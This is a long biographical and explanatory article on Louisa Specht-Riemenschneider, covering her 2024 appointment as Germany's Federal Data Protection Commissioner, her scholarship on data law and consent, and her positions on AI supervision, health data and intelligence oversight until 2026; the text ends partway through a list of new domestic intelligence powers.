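# Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider: data-law scholar and German Federal Data Protection Commissioner, 2024 to 2026

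## What does the Federal Data Protection Commissioner do, and how did Specht-Riemenschneider get the post?

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider is a German legal scholar who held a chair in civil law and data law at the University of Bonn before becoming Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. She served from 3 September 2024 until 30 September 2026, leaving early for health reasons. Moritz Hennemann, also a law professor, succeeded her.

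### The office and its limits

The German abbreviation BfDI refers to both the commissioner and the authority in Bonn that the commissioner heads. The office dates from 1978 and dealt only with data protection until 1 January 2006, when it took on freedom of information under a new federal law that gave people a right to see the records of federal bodies. EU law requires that a data protection authority take instructions from nobody, and no ministry has supervised the BfDI since 2016, according to Das Parlament's *Klare Kante gegen Gewalt* (May 2024). That article, in the weekly newspaper of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, put the staff at 301. BfDI's *Tasks and powers*, the authority's description of itself, gave a figure of around 350 during Specht-Riemenschneider's term.

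The Federal Data Protection Commissioner (BfDI) supervises the federal government's own bodies, including the ministries, the customs offices, the Federal Police and the armed forces. It also supervises job centres, statutory health insurers and the federal pension insurance. In the private sector, it is responsible for telecoms and postal companies, but only for their telecoms and postal services. The data protection authorities of the federal states supervise almost all other companies and the states' own public bodies, so a complaint about an online shop or a state school goes to one of them.

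German politicians have long complained about this division because independent authorities can interpret the same European rule differently. Manuel Höferlin, a member of parliament for the liberal FDP, counted 17 independent commissioners in a Bundestag debate transcribed in *Stenografischer Bericht, 168. Sitzung* (2024). They coordinate in a joint conference, but Höferlin argued that the constitution leaves the federation very little power to make the conference's decisions binding. The modest bill debated that day mentioned the conference in federal law for the first time and offered companies active in several states a single authority to deal with. Moritz Oppelt, of the conservative CDU/CSU, wanted fewer authorities. The parties that have governed since 2025 want to go further than the 2024 bill and move some of the states' work to Bonn, according to *New Federal Data Protection Officer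 found*, by the German technology news site heise.

The BfDI has broad powers to investigate the bodies it supervises. It may enter the premises of a federal authority or telecoms provider at any time, without concrete suspicion, and read files and stored data there, including many documents under special secrecy rules. The commissioner may also refuse to testify in court, so that people can confide in the office.

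When a public or private body violates data protection law, the commissioner can issue a warning or reprimand, order it to delete data, or ban it from processing data. These orders have bound federal authorities since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, began to apply. Before then, the commissioner could only object formally. An authority that disagrees with an order can challenge it in the administrative court. The commissioner can also fine telecoms and postal companies and federal enterprises that compete in the market, such as the KfW bank, but not ministries, which risk only an order and bad publicity.

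The BfDI is also the joint representative of all the German authorities on the European Data Protection Board, the EU body in which national authorities agree on how to apply the GDPR. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, elects the head of a state authority as deputy. The commissioner therefore represents Germany when the Board decides how the GDPR applies to companies, although the office has no power over most German companies.

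### How Germany appoints a commissioner

Section 11 of the Federal Data Protection Act, reproduced in English in activeMind.legal's *§ 11 Appointment and term of office*, sets out how the commissioner is chosen. The federal government proposes a candidate, and the Bundestag votes without debate. The candidate needs votes from more than half of the statutory number of members, so absences and abstentions in effect count as votes against. The Federal President then appoints the elected candidate. Candidates must be at least 35, must know data protection law from professional experience and must be qualified for judicial office or the higher administrative service. A term lasts five years, and the Bundestag may re-elect a commissioner once.

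Under section 12, a new commissioner's term begins when she receives the certificate of appointment, not when parliament elects her (translation in DATUREX's *§ 12 BDSG*). Accounts that date Specht-Riemenschneider's term from May 2024 confuse her election with her appointment. The law firm Ashurst's *Germany appoints Louisa Spechtas the new Federal Commissioner for Data Protection* (2024) states that the government appointed her on 13 May, three days before parliament voted.

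The Act is silent on how the government finds its candidate, and most of the trouble in 2024 arose there.

### Kelber's replacement

Her predecessor was Ulrich Kelber, a former member of parliament for the Social Democrats (SPD), whose five-year term ended on 7 January 2024. He wanted a second term. The SPD led the government at the time, in a coalition with the Greens and the FDP, and the three parties had promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to strengthen the office, so his re-election would not have been surprising.

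By mid-December 2023, no candidate had been proposed. In BvD's *BfDI* (2023), the professional association of data protection officers argued for a second term for Kelber on the strength of his record, asked for a transparent selection and predicted a long stalemate. Two days later, a press release from LOAD (2023), an association for liberal internet policy, linked to a report that Bärbel Bas, the president of the Bundestag, wanted Kelber to stay on provisionally. Under the Act, an outgoing commissioner carries on for up to six months at the request of the Bundestag's president. Kelber then became acting head of the authority.

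*Offener Brief zum BfDI*, an open letter hosted by the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik), set out the legal side of the complaint. Article 53 of the GDPR requires member states to appoint the members of their supervisory authorities through a transparent procedure, and the letter's signatories held that Germany had none. Kelber was publicly known to be seeking another term, but outsiders could not tell whether the government was considering him or anyone else. The signatories blamed the uncertainty around the office directly on the lack of a transparent procedure. Their objection is strong when applied to the search for a candidate, which German law leaves to the government of the day, but much weaker when applied to the proposal, vote and appointment, which all follow written rules.

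In practice, Konstantin Kuhle and Konstantin von Notz, deputy leaders of the FDP and Green parliamentary groups, ran the search, according to heise's *Data Protection*, which calls the process "long and agonizing". On 15 April 2024 the FDP group confirmed that the coalition had agreed on Specht-Riemenschneider, who belonged to no party. KIT's *Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider soll neue Datenschutzbeauftragte werden* (2024), published the next day, credits the proposal to the FDP and the Greens and adds that Kelber would have liked to continue.

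A later account, heise's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner announces resignation*, says only that the SPD did not want to support the incumbent, its own member, and that its two smaller coalition partners, the Greens and the FDP, then agreed on a successor. It does not explain why the SPD withheld its support.

The cabinet formally proposed Specht-Riemenschneider on 8 May. By law the proposal has to come from the interior minister, then Nancy Faeser (SPD), who called her "outstandingly qualified" for the post, as heise's *Federal Cabinet officially proposes Specht-Riemenschneider as BfDI* reported. Bitkom (2024), the digital industry's trade association, also described her as a proven expert in data protection and said that companies needed guidance on how to develop data-driven products within the law. In Bitkom's view, she would have to not only limit the risks of data use but also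 reconcile data protection with a growing number of rules meant to encourage data use.

### The argument in parliament

The Bundestag elects the commissioner without debate, so the parties argued the day before the vote, in the 15 May debate on the bill to amend the Federal Data Protection Act. Kelber's departure was already settled, and several speakers used their time to talk about him.

Carmen Wegge told Kelber that she and the SPD group were very sorry he was leaving. She said admirers in the data protection world had printed T-shirts of him, and she praised him for putting the right to data protection first whoever he was dealing with. Marc Henrichmann (CDU/CSU) called out that this was exactly why data protection had such a bad image in Germany. Höferlin, for the FDP, thanked Kelber for his often uncomfortable advice, which he thought was the kind a commissioner should give. Neither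 Wegge nor Höferlin gave a reason for replacing him.

André Hahn of the Left Party called the decision wrong and accused the coalition of crying crocodile tears, since it had had every opportunity to keep Kelber. He asked whether Kelber had lost the job because he was too persistent with the interior ministry over police and intelligence data, because he had quarreled with the health minister about electronic patient records, or because the coalition parties had traded posts. Hahn brought no evidence for any of these motives, so his questions are evidence of little more than the opposition's suspicions.

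Hahn also objected to a post on X in which Marco Buschmann, the FDP justice minister, had written that Germany would now get an "enabling" kind of data protection. Hahn took this as poisoned praise that already implied a lazy compromise, and hoped that Specht-Riemenschneider would treat it as a spur to be at least as critical and independent as Kelber. Buschmann's remark is reported here by an opponent, which calls for some care, but it is the nearest thing in that exchange to a coalition argument for the change, namely that the new commissioner would help lawful uses of data along. Das Parlament expected much the same of her, writing that she saw digitalisation as a great opportunity and preferred high technical standards to many restrictions on collecting and using data.

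That message also had an audience outside the coalition. Oppelt told the chamber about a mayor in his constituency whose office has three doors. They had to stay open as a fire escape route, but a visiting data protection inspector required the mayor to lock them whenever he went out. The doors have stayed open. The story suggests the mood among conservatives, who wanted the bill to cut German data protection back to the minimum that EU law requires. It proves nothing about Kelber, and the inspector was evidently not from the BfDI.

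### The vote and the wait

The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2024) listed the election as item 11 for Thursday 16 May, without debate. Specht-Riemenschneider was the coalition's only candidate, and the parliamentary groups had already interviewed her. She won by 476 votes to 100, with 70 abstentions, according to Aussiedlerbote's *German Parliament Chooses Specht-Riemenschneider as New Data Protection Officer*. That is just under 74 percent of 646 votes, which fits the "almost three quarters" of votes cast that Das Parlament reported two days later. The coalition parties held about 415 seats, so at least some sixty of her votes must have come from outside the coalition. Whatever the parties thought of Kelber's treatment, few held it against his successor. She was the youngest person to win the post and the second woman, after Andrea Voßhoff, who held it from 2014 to 2019.

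Nothing further happened with the appointment for fifteen weeks. Kelber's six months as acting commissioner ended on 7 July. A few days earlier, heise's *BfDI Kelber* reported that he had used his farewell to warn against a "blinkered digitalization" that puts working functions above everything else. Heise had reported in May that, as a fallback after Kelber's term, a senior official, Jürgen Müller, would head the authority, but without the commissioner's European powers. Müller could keep the office in Bonn running, while the joint German seat on the European Data Protection Board presumably fell to the deputy from the states. This arrangement lasted about eight weeks.

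Her existing job seems to have caused the delay. The data protection association GDD wrote to the Bundestag's interior committee on 18 June that civil service law was evidently holding up her start. GDD's *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* explains that a professor at a state university is usually a civil servant of that state. Appointment as BfDI creates a new official relationship with the federation, which normally dissolves the old one. The state may take the person back afterwards but doesn't have to, and if it declines, the former commissioner goes into retirement. GDD calculated that someone elected at the minimum age of 35 who serves the maximum of two terms could face retirement at 45.

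The association proposed adopting the rule for members of parliament, whose civil service posts are suspended while they sit in the Bundestag. A departing commissioner would have three months to apply to return to an equivalent post, and professors would return to their own university. GDD was concerned that if taking the job meant risking a secure state-level post, the government would struggle to recruit experts with the qualifications the GDPR requires. This concern is more practical than the dispute over Kelber, and it would apply to any professor, whichever party nominated them.

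Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier handed Specht-Riemenschneider her certificate of appointment on 3 September 2024, almost eight months after Kelber's regular term had ended. Bitkom (2024) welcomed her to "one of the most important offices in Germany" and noted how much discretion the commissioner has. In the press release on her appointment (BfDI, 2024), she named health, artificial intelligence and security as her main subjects, and promised to draw clear red lines and offer constructive solutions that stay within them. By law, her term would have lasted until 2029, but she announced her resignation. MLex's *Hennemann elected as Germany's new data protection commissioner* (2026) reported that the Bundestag elected Hennemann on 25 June 2026 and that Specht-Riemenschneider agreed to stay until 30 September. The authority therefore did not need a caretaker this time.

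## How did she come to data law, and what did she argue as a scholar and adviser?

Specht-Riemenschneider came to data protection from private law, which governs contracts, copyright and other claims between citizens. Her publications up to 2021 deal at length with what companies may do with their customers' data and hardly at all with police or intelligence files, whose handling she later had to supervise. German lawyers now call her field data law. In the 2019 handbook *Datenrecht in der Digitalisierung*, Specht-Riemenschneider, Werry and Werry offered a first definition of it, which covers data protection as well as property rights in data, contracts for passing data on, competition law and creditors' access to data.

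### From Bremen to Bonn

She comes from Oldenburg in north-west Germany and studied law at Bremen from October 2004 to July 2009, specialising in data protection and consumer protection. In *Professorenvorstellung* (2018), a self-portrait for a Bonn law journal, she says she chose Bremen for its football club and for that specialisation. As a student she sat on a commission that assessed a master's programme, where she met Thomas Dreier, a law professor in Karlsruhe, who offered her a doctoral post. She moved to Karlsruhe on the day of her last written examination.

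She worked for Dreier at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology but received her doctorate from the University of Freiburg, on 25 May 2011. Her CV (University of Bonn, *Prof. Dr. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider*) and her official biography (BfDI, *Prof. Dr. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider*) both give Freiburg, and an older account that gives Bremen is wrong.

She passed the second state examination, which qualifies German lawyers for judicial office, in May 2013. From June 2013 to September 2015 she practised copyright and press law as a partner in a small Frankfurt firm. She soon missed spending more time on legal questions than a client would pay for. In January 2014, while still in practice, she returned to Dreier's chair to start her habilitation, the post-doctoral thesis that German law faculties traditionally require of a full professor.

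She became a junior professor at Cologne in October 2015 and a full professor at Passau in January 2017, a few months before she completed her habilitation at Freiburg on 18 May 2017. On 1 April 2018 she took up her chair at Bonn, which then covered civil law, information law and data law. The chair's title later grew, and the University of Bonn's *Chair of Civil Law, Data Economy Law, Data Protection Law, Digitalisation Law* page now adds artificial intelligence law. She published as Louisa Specht until about 2019.

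### Paying with personal data

Her doctoral thesis, published in 2012, was titled, in rough translation, "Consequences of the Commercialisation of Informational Self-Determination". Informational self-determination is the right to decide, in principle, who may use one's personal data and for what. German courts derive it from the constitution. She took the trade in such data as a fact and asked how civil law should deal with it, including what people promise when they consent, what the company owes them in return, and whether they have a claim to part of the value.

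These questions are awkward because contract law lets parties agree on anything that no rule forbids, whereas data protection law forbids processing personal data unless the person consents or another rule allows it. Specht (2017), in *Datenverwertungsverträge zwischen Datenschutz und Vertragsfreiheit*, worked through this conflict using the case of someone who registers with a social network that charges no money.

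Under the German Civil Code, the content of a contract depends on how an objective observer would understand what the two sides declared. The network's privacy policy explains which data it wants and why. She argued that an observer who knows how such services work would no longer regard this one as free, and would conclude that users owe their data and consent in exchange. Consent has to be part of the exchange because the threat of GDPR fines makes data without permission almost worthless to the company. She excluded data that the company needs anyway to provide the service. She also excluded the traces that people leave when they use a search engine or browse without registering, because these people have not shown any intention to be bound by a contract.

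The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018, rejected the idea of consent as payment in its guidelines of November 2017. Specht answered that civil law leaves almost no alternative to her reading, because a contract means whatever its parties' declarations mean. Her argument shows what the user has promised, but it doesn't settle the authorities' concern, which was whether consent can still be free when a service is provided in exchange for it. She accepted that civil law and data protection law do not yet fit together. For instance, a user may withdraw consent at any time, and it was unclear what then happens to the contract. She wanted the legislature to decide, through a new law of data contracts and cautious changes to data protection law.

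### Against a general ownership of data

The federal research ministry funded *Datenrechte* (2017), a report by Specht and the economist Wolfgang Kerber on who owns data when people trade them. Specht compared German and American law in the first part, and Kerber analysed the public debate in the second.

German law recognises ownership only of physical things, so a company can own a hard disk but not the data on it. Specht and Kerber found no general ownership of data in the United States either, and they advised against creating it. They argued that exclusive rights must remain the exception in a free legal order and need a problem that justifies them. Copyright addresses such a problem, because authors would earn little if anyone could copy their work for free, but data mostly present no such problem. In her article on data contracts, Specht discusses a case where an exclusive right might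 help, that of a tractor whose sensors record soil conditions. The data could belong to the maker of the tractor, the maker of the software, the keeper or the driver, and nobody can say which. But the interests at stake on a farm differ so much from those in a social network that the report recommended seeking solutions sector by sector.

Companies can also trade data by contract without owning them. Broadcasters pay to show an event because the organiser controls access to the venue, even though no one has an exclusive right in the event. However, a contract binds only the people who signed it.

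Kerber's part adds the example of connected cars. Manufacturers prefer a technical design that sends the car's data to them first, which gives them control over independent repair shops and other services that need the same data. He found no good economic reason for a general right in machine-generated data and thought tailored rights of access might work better. The report notes that no thorough studies had shown whether existing contract law holds back the trade in data. Its legal conclusions add that, under any of these options, data protection should continue to restrict every dealing in personal data.

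### When technology replaces the contract

Specht-Riemenschneider's habilitation thesis, *Diktat der Technik* ("The Dictate of Technology"), appeared in 2019 and runs to almost 500 pages. The publisher's summary, printed in *Kritische Vierteljahresschrift für Gesetzgebung und Rechtswissenschaft* (2018), uses an e-book as an example to explain the problem the thesis addresses.

A seller who does not want customers to copy the book could ban copying in the contract. A court could then strike down the ban if it broke a statutory prohibition, offended good morals or was an unfair standard term. If the seller instead builds copy protection into the file, customers still cannot copy the book, but there is no clause for a court to examine. In practice, the protection also prevents copying that copyright law permits for certain purposes. The thesis develops mechanisms to stop technology from undermining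 the law in this way.

Its working subtitle referred to restoring substance to private autonomy, the freedom to arrange one's own legal affairs. Lawyers distinguish formal autonomy, where nobody forces a person to sign, from material autonomy, where the person has a real choice. She returned to this distinction a few years later in her criticism of consent.

Copyright also led her to artificial intelligence. She spoke on rights in AI output in January 2020 and published an article in 2021 on whether copyright protects what algorithms produce. Its subtitle pairs a "phase model" for existing law with the protection of investment as a possible reform. German copyright requires a human creator, so applying a phase model presumably means checking each stage of the work for human creative choices. Protection of investment would reward whoever paid for the system, even if no human had created anything.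 EU law has a similar rule for databases, which can be protected for the substantial investment in them without any creativity. In another article, from 2020, she argued that manufacturers are liable for products that customers cannot use in compliance with data protection law.

### Why consent is not enough

By 2022 Specht-Riemenschneider was calling for much more than a law of data contracts. In a lecture at Mainz on 2 June, *Datenrecht, Datenmacht, Datenschutz* (2022), she argued that people cannot make self-determined decisions about their personal data even if they want to, and that data protection law needs a fundamental rethink. *Datenschutzrecht als Verbraucherschutzrecht* (2022), her editorial for a consumer law journal the following month, gives the reasoning in more detail.

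She wrote that data protection law had itself created markets in data by letting people consent to the private use of their data. Freedom of contract in these markets is only formal. Companies have to inform users, but the notices are so long that people click without reading them. This is even rational, since reading every notice would take more time than it seems to be worth. People who do read them find it hard to judge the long-term risks, which often arise only when someone combines their data with other data, so they give more weight to the immediate benefit.

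The next problem is what economists call a negative externality, in which one person's welfare depends on something that another person controls. Better information would not solve it. She compares it to traffic fumes that make people on a main road ill. Personal data usually concern several people, and her example is a medical record, which describes both the patient's treatment and the doctor's performance. A patient who lets a company use the record weighs the benefits and risks for herself, but part of the harm falls on the doctor, who has not agreed to it. As long as patients leave that harm out of their decisions, they will disclose more than would be best for everyone together.

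Companies can also draw conclusions about people who disclose little. If many users reveal both how they dress and their sexual orientation, a company can guess the orientation of someone who has revealed only how he dresses. If an applicant does not mention a health indicator, an insurer may infer that she does not have it.

She also describes society's overall level of data protection as a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including people who do nothing to maintain it, while the reward for giving data away, such as the use of an online service, goes to the individual. A rational person will therefore give their data away, and if everyone does so, everyone is worse off.

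Sometimes the market also fails because people use data too little. Her example is software that detects brain tumours without a contrast agent. Training it requires data from many patients. These data exist, but the patients' consent does not cover research. The transaction does not account for the benefit to future patients, and legal uncertainty makes using the data expensive.

She proposed four measures, which she wanted together:

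1. Technical tools that manage people's consent for them, known as personal information management systems, with a legal framework that makes them workable.
2. Mandatory rules in many parts of data protection law, including people's rights over their data, so that a contract cannot remove them.
3. Absolute bans on especially dangerous processing, whatever the person has agreed to.
4. Statutory permission to process data in the public interest under specific conditions, such as the use of a data trust.

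The consent tools would help with unread notices but would not protect the doctor, since even a perfectly informed patient reveals something about him. She therefore also wanted rules and bans that apply regardless of what individuals agree to. The bans are the least developed part of the proposal. The editorial does not name any processing dangerous enough to forbid, which leaves open how far the law would override people who want to share their data. She also relies on economic theory and other scholars' research, and has no measurements of her own to show how large each failure is.

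### Data trusts

Specht-Riemenschneider set out her view of data trusts for the Bundestag's digital committee in *Öffentliche Anhörung des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021). A data trust is an intermediary that manages access to data on behalf of others under set rules.

She told the committee that organisations share little data because few laws oblige them to, they lack suitable institutions and technology, and nobody is sure what data protection law allows. She opposed a general duty to share, arguing that it would not respect data holders' constitutional rights, including the protection of their trade secrets. She wanted parliament to create rights of access only in sectors that need them. She made an exception for research, proposing a special law on research data that would let health researchers, for instance, obtain data from the food sector.

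People were using the term "data trust" for very different things, from an app that handles consent to an outside body that stores data from cars. She wrote that these have only one thing in common, which is that someone provides access to data in another's interest. They are not trusts in the strict legal sense, because a trustee normally receives full legal title, and nobody has such title to data. She therefore warned against a single set of rules for all of them and preferred incentives to more bureaucracy. She also wanted the law to state clearly that a data trust may give or withdraw consent on a person's behalf.

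A Bonn research project with the Fraunhofer institutes built such a trust for health data between January 2022 and December 2024. According to the University of Bonn's *Health Data Trust Real-World Lab* page, a hospital makes its data available for a limited time in a secure environment. Researchers send in their algorithm, which analyses the data there, and they receive only aggregated results. User fees cover the costs. The project replaced what it called cumbersome consent procedures with this protected access, which in its own assessment does not infringe informational self-determination. Patients may be safer if their records never leave the hospital, but they have less say over the research.

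### Advice on platforms and consumers

From 1 December 2018 she was deputy chair, and later chair, of the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs, an expert body that advises the federal ministry responsible for consumer protection. In June 2020 the council published an opinion on how to be fair to consumers when regulating platforms that connect users.

She also wrote two opinions for vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. In one, from June 2020, she proposed guidelines for implementing Article 17 of the EU copyright directive, which makes large upload platforms liable for what their users post. In the other, from January 2021, she and fellow law professor Franz Hofmann called for duties of care that depend on a platform's function, so that a company that does several things can have different duties for each. She spoke to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee about platform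 regulation in October 2020 and about the copyright reform in April 2021.

The Greens and the FDP, which put her forward in 2024, had both heard her speak years earlier. According to her University of Bonn CV, she took part in a discussion on data power held by the Green parliamentary group in September 2016 and spoke to an FDP expert committee on data ownership in October 2017. She also spoke to the Bremen branch of the CDU in 2019. These appearances do not explain her selection.

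### The Data Institute and the Bonn centre for medical data

The 2021 coalition agreement promised a federal Data Institute that would make data more available, set standards and establish data trusts. Specht-Riemenschneider co-wrote a proposal for it in June 2022. That October she joined the institute's four-member founding commission, according to ECONtribute's *Cluster Member Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider Advises on Establishing the New German Data Institute* (2022). A December press release from the economics ministry (BMWK, 2022) also lists the economist Andreas Peichl as a member.

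In *Ein Dateninstitut für Deutschland* (2023), Specht-Riemenschneider described the commission's method to a conference of social and economic researchers. The members looked at about 40 cases in Germany and abroad where data sharing did not work, grouped the problems, and worked out what an institute would have to do about them. They considered its legal form last. Three cases illustrated the need: a platform for municipal transport data, research on long Covid, and the gas price brake, a subsidy for energy bills that the state could target better with better data.

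The RatSWD, a council that advises the government on research data, wanted the institute to act as a data trustee. She told the researchers that the institute would probably not meet their need for data trusts and could not change the laws that stood in their way. She proposed using the planned research data law instead. It could provide a legal basis for private trusts, set up a state trust that combines data for short periods, and let researchers request data from companies. The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, post and energy, would decide on the requests. Very small companies would be exempt.

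The official biography is generous in crediting her with overseeing the institute's establishment, since in 2024 the RfII, the German council for scientific information infrastructures, still described the institute as a government project in planning.

In early 2024, Specht-Riemenschneider founded the Centre for Medical Data Usability and Translation (ZMDT) at Bonn with Alexander Radbruch, a neuroradiologist who also has legal training, and they became its directors. According to Universitätsklinikum Bonn's *Medizinische Daten sicher und sinnvoll nutzen* (2025), Radbruch sees many clinical research projects fail because nobody has settled the data protection questions, or because researchers are not allowed to use data that hospitals have already collected. The centre gives such projects legal support and also comments on draft laws.

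One of these comments, the University of Bonn's *Comments on the draft Health Data Use Act (GDNG-RefE)*, applies her criticism of consent to a 2023 government bill. Valid consent normally requires a specific purpose, but researchers often cannot know in advance what they will want to study. German medical researchers have a form for broader consent, but the centre considers it far too long for patients. The law also allows some research without consent if the benefits outweigh the patients' interests, but a hospital that weighs them wrongly breaks the law. The centre therefore asked for clear statutory permission, including for anonymising data, and warned that the draft might allow less research than existing law.

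Philipp Vollmuth stood in for her as director while she was commissioner. In February 2026 the centre began a three-year project to design a legal basis for sharing data among the cancer centres of the university hospitals in Aachen, Bonn, Cologne and Düsseldorf, according to the University of Bonn's *Development of a robust legal framework for a shared data space*.

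## What did she do as Commissioner about AI, health data and security?

On the day of her appointment, Specht-Riemenschneider promised to show people what they could do within her red lines, a "corridor of the possible", as BfDI reported. She told her first press conference that she did not want to be reduced to a naysayer, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner wants to focus on AI, security and health*. This approach only works if her office hears about projects early. Kelber had often complained that ministries sent him draft laws late and then ignored his comments, so she asked them to involve her sooner.

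She mostly gave advice and guidance on AI and health data. She came into open conflict with the government over security, and parliament decided against her.

### Who should supervise the AI Act?

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on those who make or use high-risk systems. Each member state must name authorities to enforce it. Specht-Riemenschneider wanted Germany to choose the federal and state data protection authorities. She argued that they were completely independent, already employed AI experts and would cost comparatively little to use. Volker Wissing, then the digital minister, had already backed the Federal Network Agency in May 2024.

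There is a reasonable case for the Agency. Much of the AI Act works like product safety law, in which manufacturers must show that a product meets requirements and an authority then checks what is on the market. The Agency already does these checks for radio equipment. It is also a single body, whereas her proposal would have involved the state authorities too, and they might have interpreted the rules differently.

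Her point about independence matters most where the state uses AI, such as when police search for a face in a crowd. The Agency is part of the federal administration, so one part of the government would be checking another. Her claims about expertise and cost are harder to assess without figures, and she was also arguing for her own office to gain responsibilities.

The digital ministry's draft law implementing the AI Act, published in September 2025, gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency. But the GDPR applies alongside the AI Act, so the BfDI still supervises how federal bodies handle personal data when they use AI.

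### Personal data inside AI models

At the same press conference, Specht-Riemenschneider raised the question of whether unlawfully collected training data can make an AI system unlawful to use, which the German authorities were discussing under the name "risk of infection". For example, a company might collect millions of photographs from the internet without permission and train a facial recognition system on them. Deleting the photographs afterwards does not undo the training. If the law counts the violation against the system, a police force that had no part in collecting the photographs might break the law by using it, but if the law ignores the violation, the company profits from it.

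She named the face search services PimEyes and Clearview as examples, but said the same problem affects research data and needs a general solution, which she did not yet have.

The European Data Protection Board gave a partial answer in December 2024. If a model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make its later use unlawful under the GDPR. If the model still contains personal data, the authorities must judge each case, and an organisation that uses someone else's model should check how the developer obtained the data. It is hard to establish whether personal data remain in a large language model, which can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

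In 2025 the office consulted researchers, companies, public bodies and civil society groups on these problems. According to BfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026), its annual report for 2025, the consultation dealt mainly with the legal grounds for developing and using AI and with how people can enforce their rights. Someone who finds a false entry about herself in a database can ask the operator to correct or delete it, but a language model has no such entry, so it is much less clear what the developer would have to change.

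The office used the results to write a guide for federal authorities that want to use AI. Specht-Riemenschneider said it had been very well received. The guide is not binding, but authorities can use it to learn how their supervisor interprets the law before they buy a system.

In an interview in the annual report, she explained why she preferred this kind of work to general warnings. When lawyers developed the principles of data protection about fifty years ago, including transparency and the rule that data may be used only for a set purpose, they had very different processing in mind. Nobody can fully trace what a large AI model does with its data. She called the trade-off between AI's benefits and these principles the great question of our time, and thought it wrong to treat a useful technology as disreputable from the start.

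She had also promised real-world laboratories for AI. In early 2026, her office started ReguLab, a "sandbox" in which innovators can work through a project with the regulator. She left that September, so ReguLab had little time to produce results under her.

### Patient records and health research

Germany's electronic patient record is a digital file in which doctors and hospitals store a patient's documents. Statutory health insurers, which the BfDI supervises, provide the record, and since 2025 they have created one for every insured person who does not object.

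Specht-Riemenschneider supported the record and regretted that people so often set data protection against digitalisation in healthcare. In 2024 she argued that the record and researchers' access to health data would succeed only with high standards of data protection and IT security. She wanted systems that worked well and gave people no reason to doubt the level of protection, and she wanted doctors and patients involved in achieving this. She made the same argument in May 2026, when she presented her last annual report. According to Heise, she thought many citizens were open to the record but needed more information about it.

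She also brought her academic criticism of consent into office. At the 2024 press conference, she said legislators have a duty to say more clearly which uses of data are socially desirable and to write rules for them. She considered it unfair to leave all the responsibility to individuals and the organisations that process their data. Research is the obvious example of a socially desirable use, since as a scholar she had already called for clear statutory permission for it.

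To anticipate problems further off, the office also invited researchers, politicians, companies and public authorities to discuss future medical technology, including brain-computer interfaces and swarm learning, a method of training a shared model without pooling the data. Specht-Riemenschneider was struck that paralysed people can now control a computer, or even walk, with the help of data from their nervous system. She said that data protection must not prevent this, but that the law also had to deal with the misuse of such data. The office planned to pass its findings on to parliament for use in regulating the field.

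This was advice, and its effect on any particular law is hard to trace. The dispute over the intelligence services was much more concrete.

### Who should watch the intelligence services?

Germany has a foreign intelligence service, the BND, and a domestic one, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV). The BfDI checks how they handle personal data. A separate body, the Independent Control Council, reviews surveillance by the BND. Before Specht-Riemenschneider took office, the government was considering moving data protection oversight to the Council.

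She rejected the idea of the transfer on her first day but was open to working more closely with the Council. Five weeks later, she wrote an open letter about the transfer to several ministers, including those for justice, defence and the economy (Specht-Riemenschneider, 2024, *Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*).

She had also inherited a lawsuit that shows how the two bodies' responsibilities overlap. Kelber had asked to see the orders behind some of the BND's hacking operations against foreigners abroad. The BND refused, arguing that only the Council could review whether those orders were lawful. Kelber lodged a formal objection with the Chancellery, which oversees the BND. The Chancellery sided with the BND, so he sued in May 2024. Specht-Riemenschneider replaced him as plaintiff that September.

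In May 2026 she called it "complete nonsense" to give the intelligence services more powers while removing them from data protection oversight. She argued that the state can justify intruding on fundamental rights only if somebody effectively checks the intrusion. She also denied that oversight got in the BND's way. The service had 6,500 employees, and three people in her office supervised it. It is hard to believe that three people were a serious burden on a service of that size, but they could probably examine little of its work. A supporter of the Council could use that as an argument for the transfer.

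The government maintained that the reform would strengthen oversight, as Nina Warken, the minister in charge of the BND, told the Bundestag in September 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). In 2024, the Federal Constitutional Court had objected to how the BND handled communications within Germany and required full-time oversight similar to that of a court (Biselli 2026, *Zwischen Schreddern und Nachbessern*). The ruling is a good reason to strengthen the Council, but it does not obviously require the BfDI to give up its own role.

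### Her objections to the new security powers

Besides objecting to the transfer, she warned when presenting the annual report in May 2026 that the security authorities' powers were growing in breadth and intensity while the government restricted oversight of those authorities. She said this had reached a level she did not consider permissible in Germany.

Under its data retention plan, the government wanted telecoms companies to keep a record of each customer's internet addresses for three months, so that investigators could later identify suspects. The European Court of Justice allows such storage only for as long as absolutely necessary, and Specht-Riemenschneider said the government had not shown why it needed three months. Her objection left open the possibility of a lawful version, though she thought there was very little room for one.

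She took a similar position on facial recognition in 2024. She said that the law already allowed it in certain areas but that the police could not search freely available internet images for every kind of crime.

Her views on age checks are perhaps the clearest example of the "corridor" she had promised. She preferred a digital wallet to software that estimates age from the face. The wallet would confirm that a person is old enough without passing on their date of birth. But she wanted assurance that nobody could build a profile by combining the different pieces of information it confirmed.

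### The intelligence reform

The interior ministry published its draft reform of intelligence law in July 2026. The draft was about 700 pages long, and associations had seven working days to comment, according to Leisegang's *Ein erheblicher Überwachungsdruck für die Gesellschaft* (2026).

German intelligence services had mainly gathered information and left intervention to the police. Many Germans regard this separation as a lesson from the Nazi secret police. The reform gives both services powers to intervene themselves. beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) lists what the BfV may do under the law as passed:

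- It may disable weapons or explosives, block or redirect data during a cyberattack, delete or falsify data stored for hostile purposes, and feed false information to those involved.
- It may secretly enter homes under strict conditions and with prior approval, for instance to copy data from a device.
- It may search computers remotely, monitor encrypted communications, analyse data with AI and compare faces with images on the internet.
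- It may request information from companies such as payment services, online platforms and car manufacturers.

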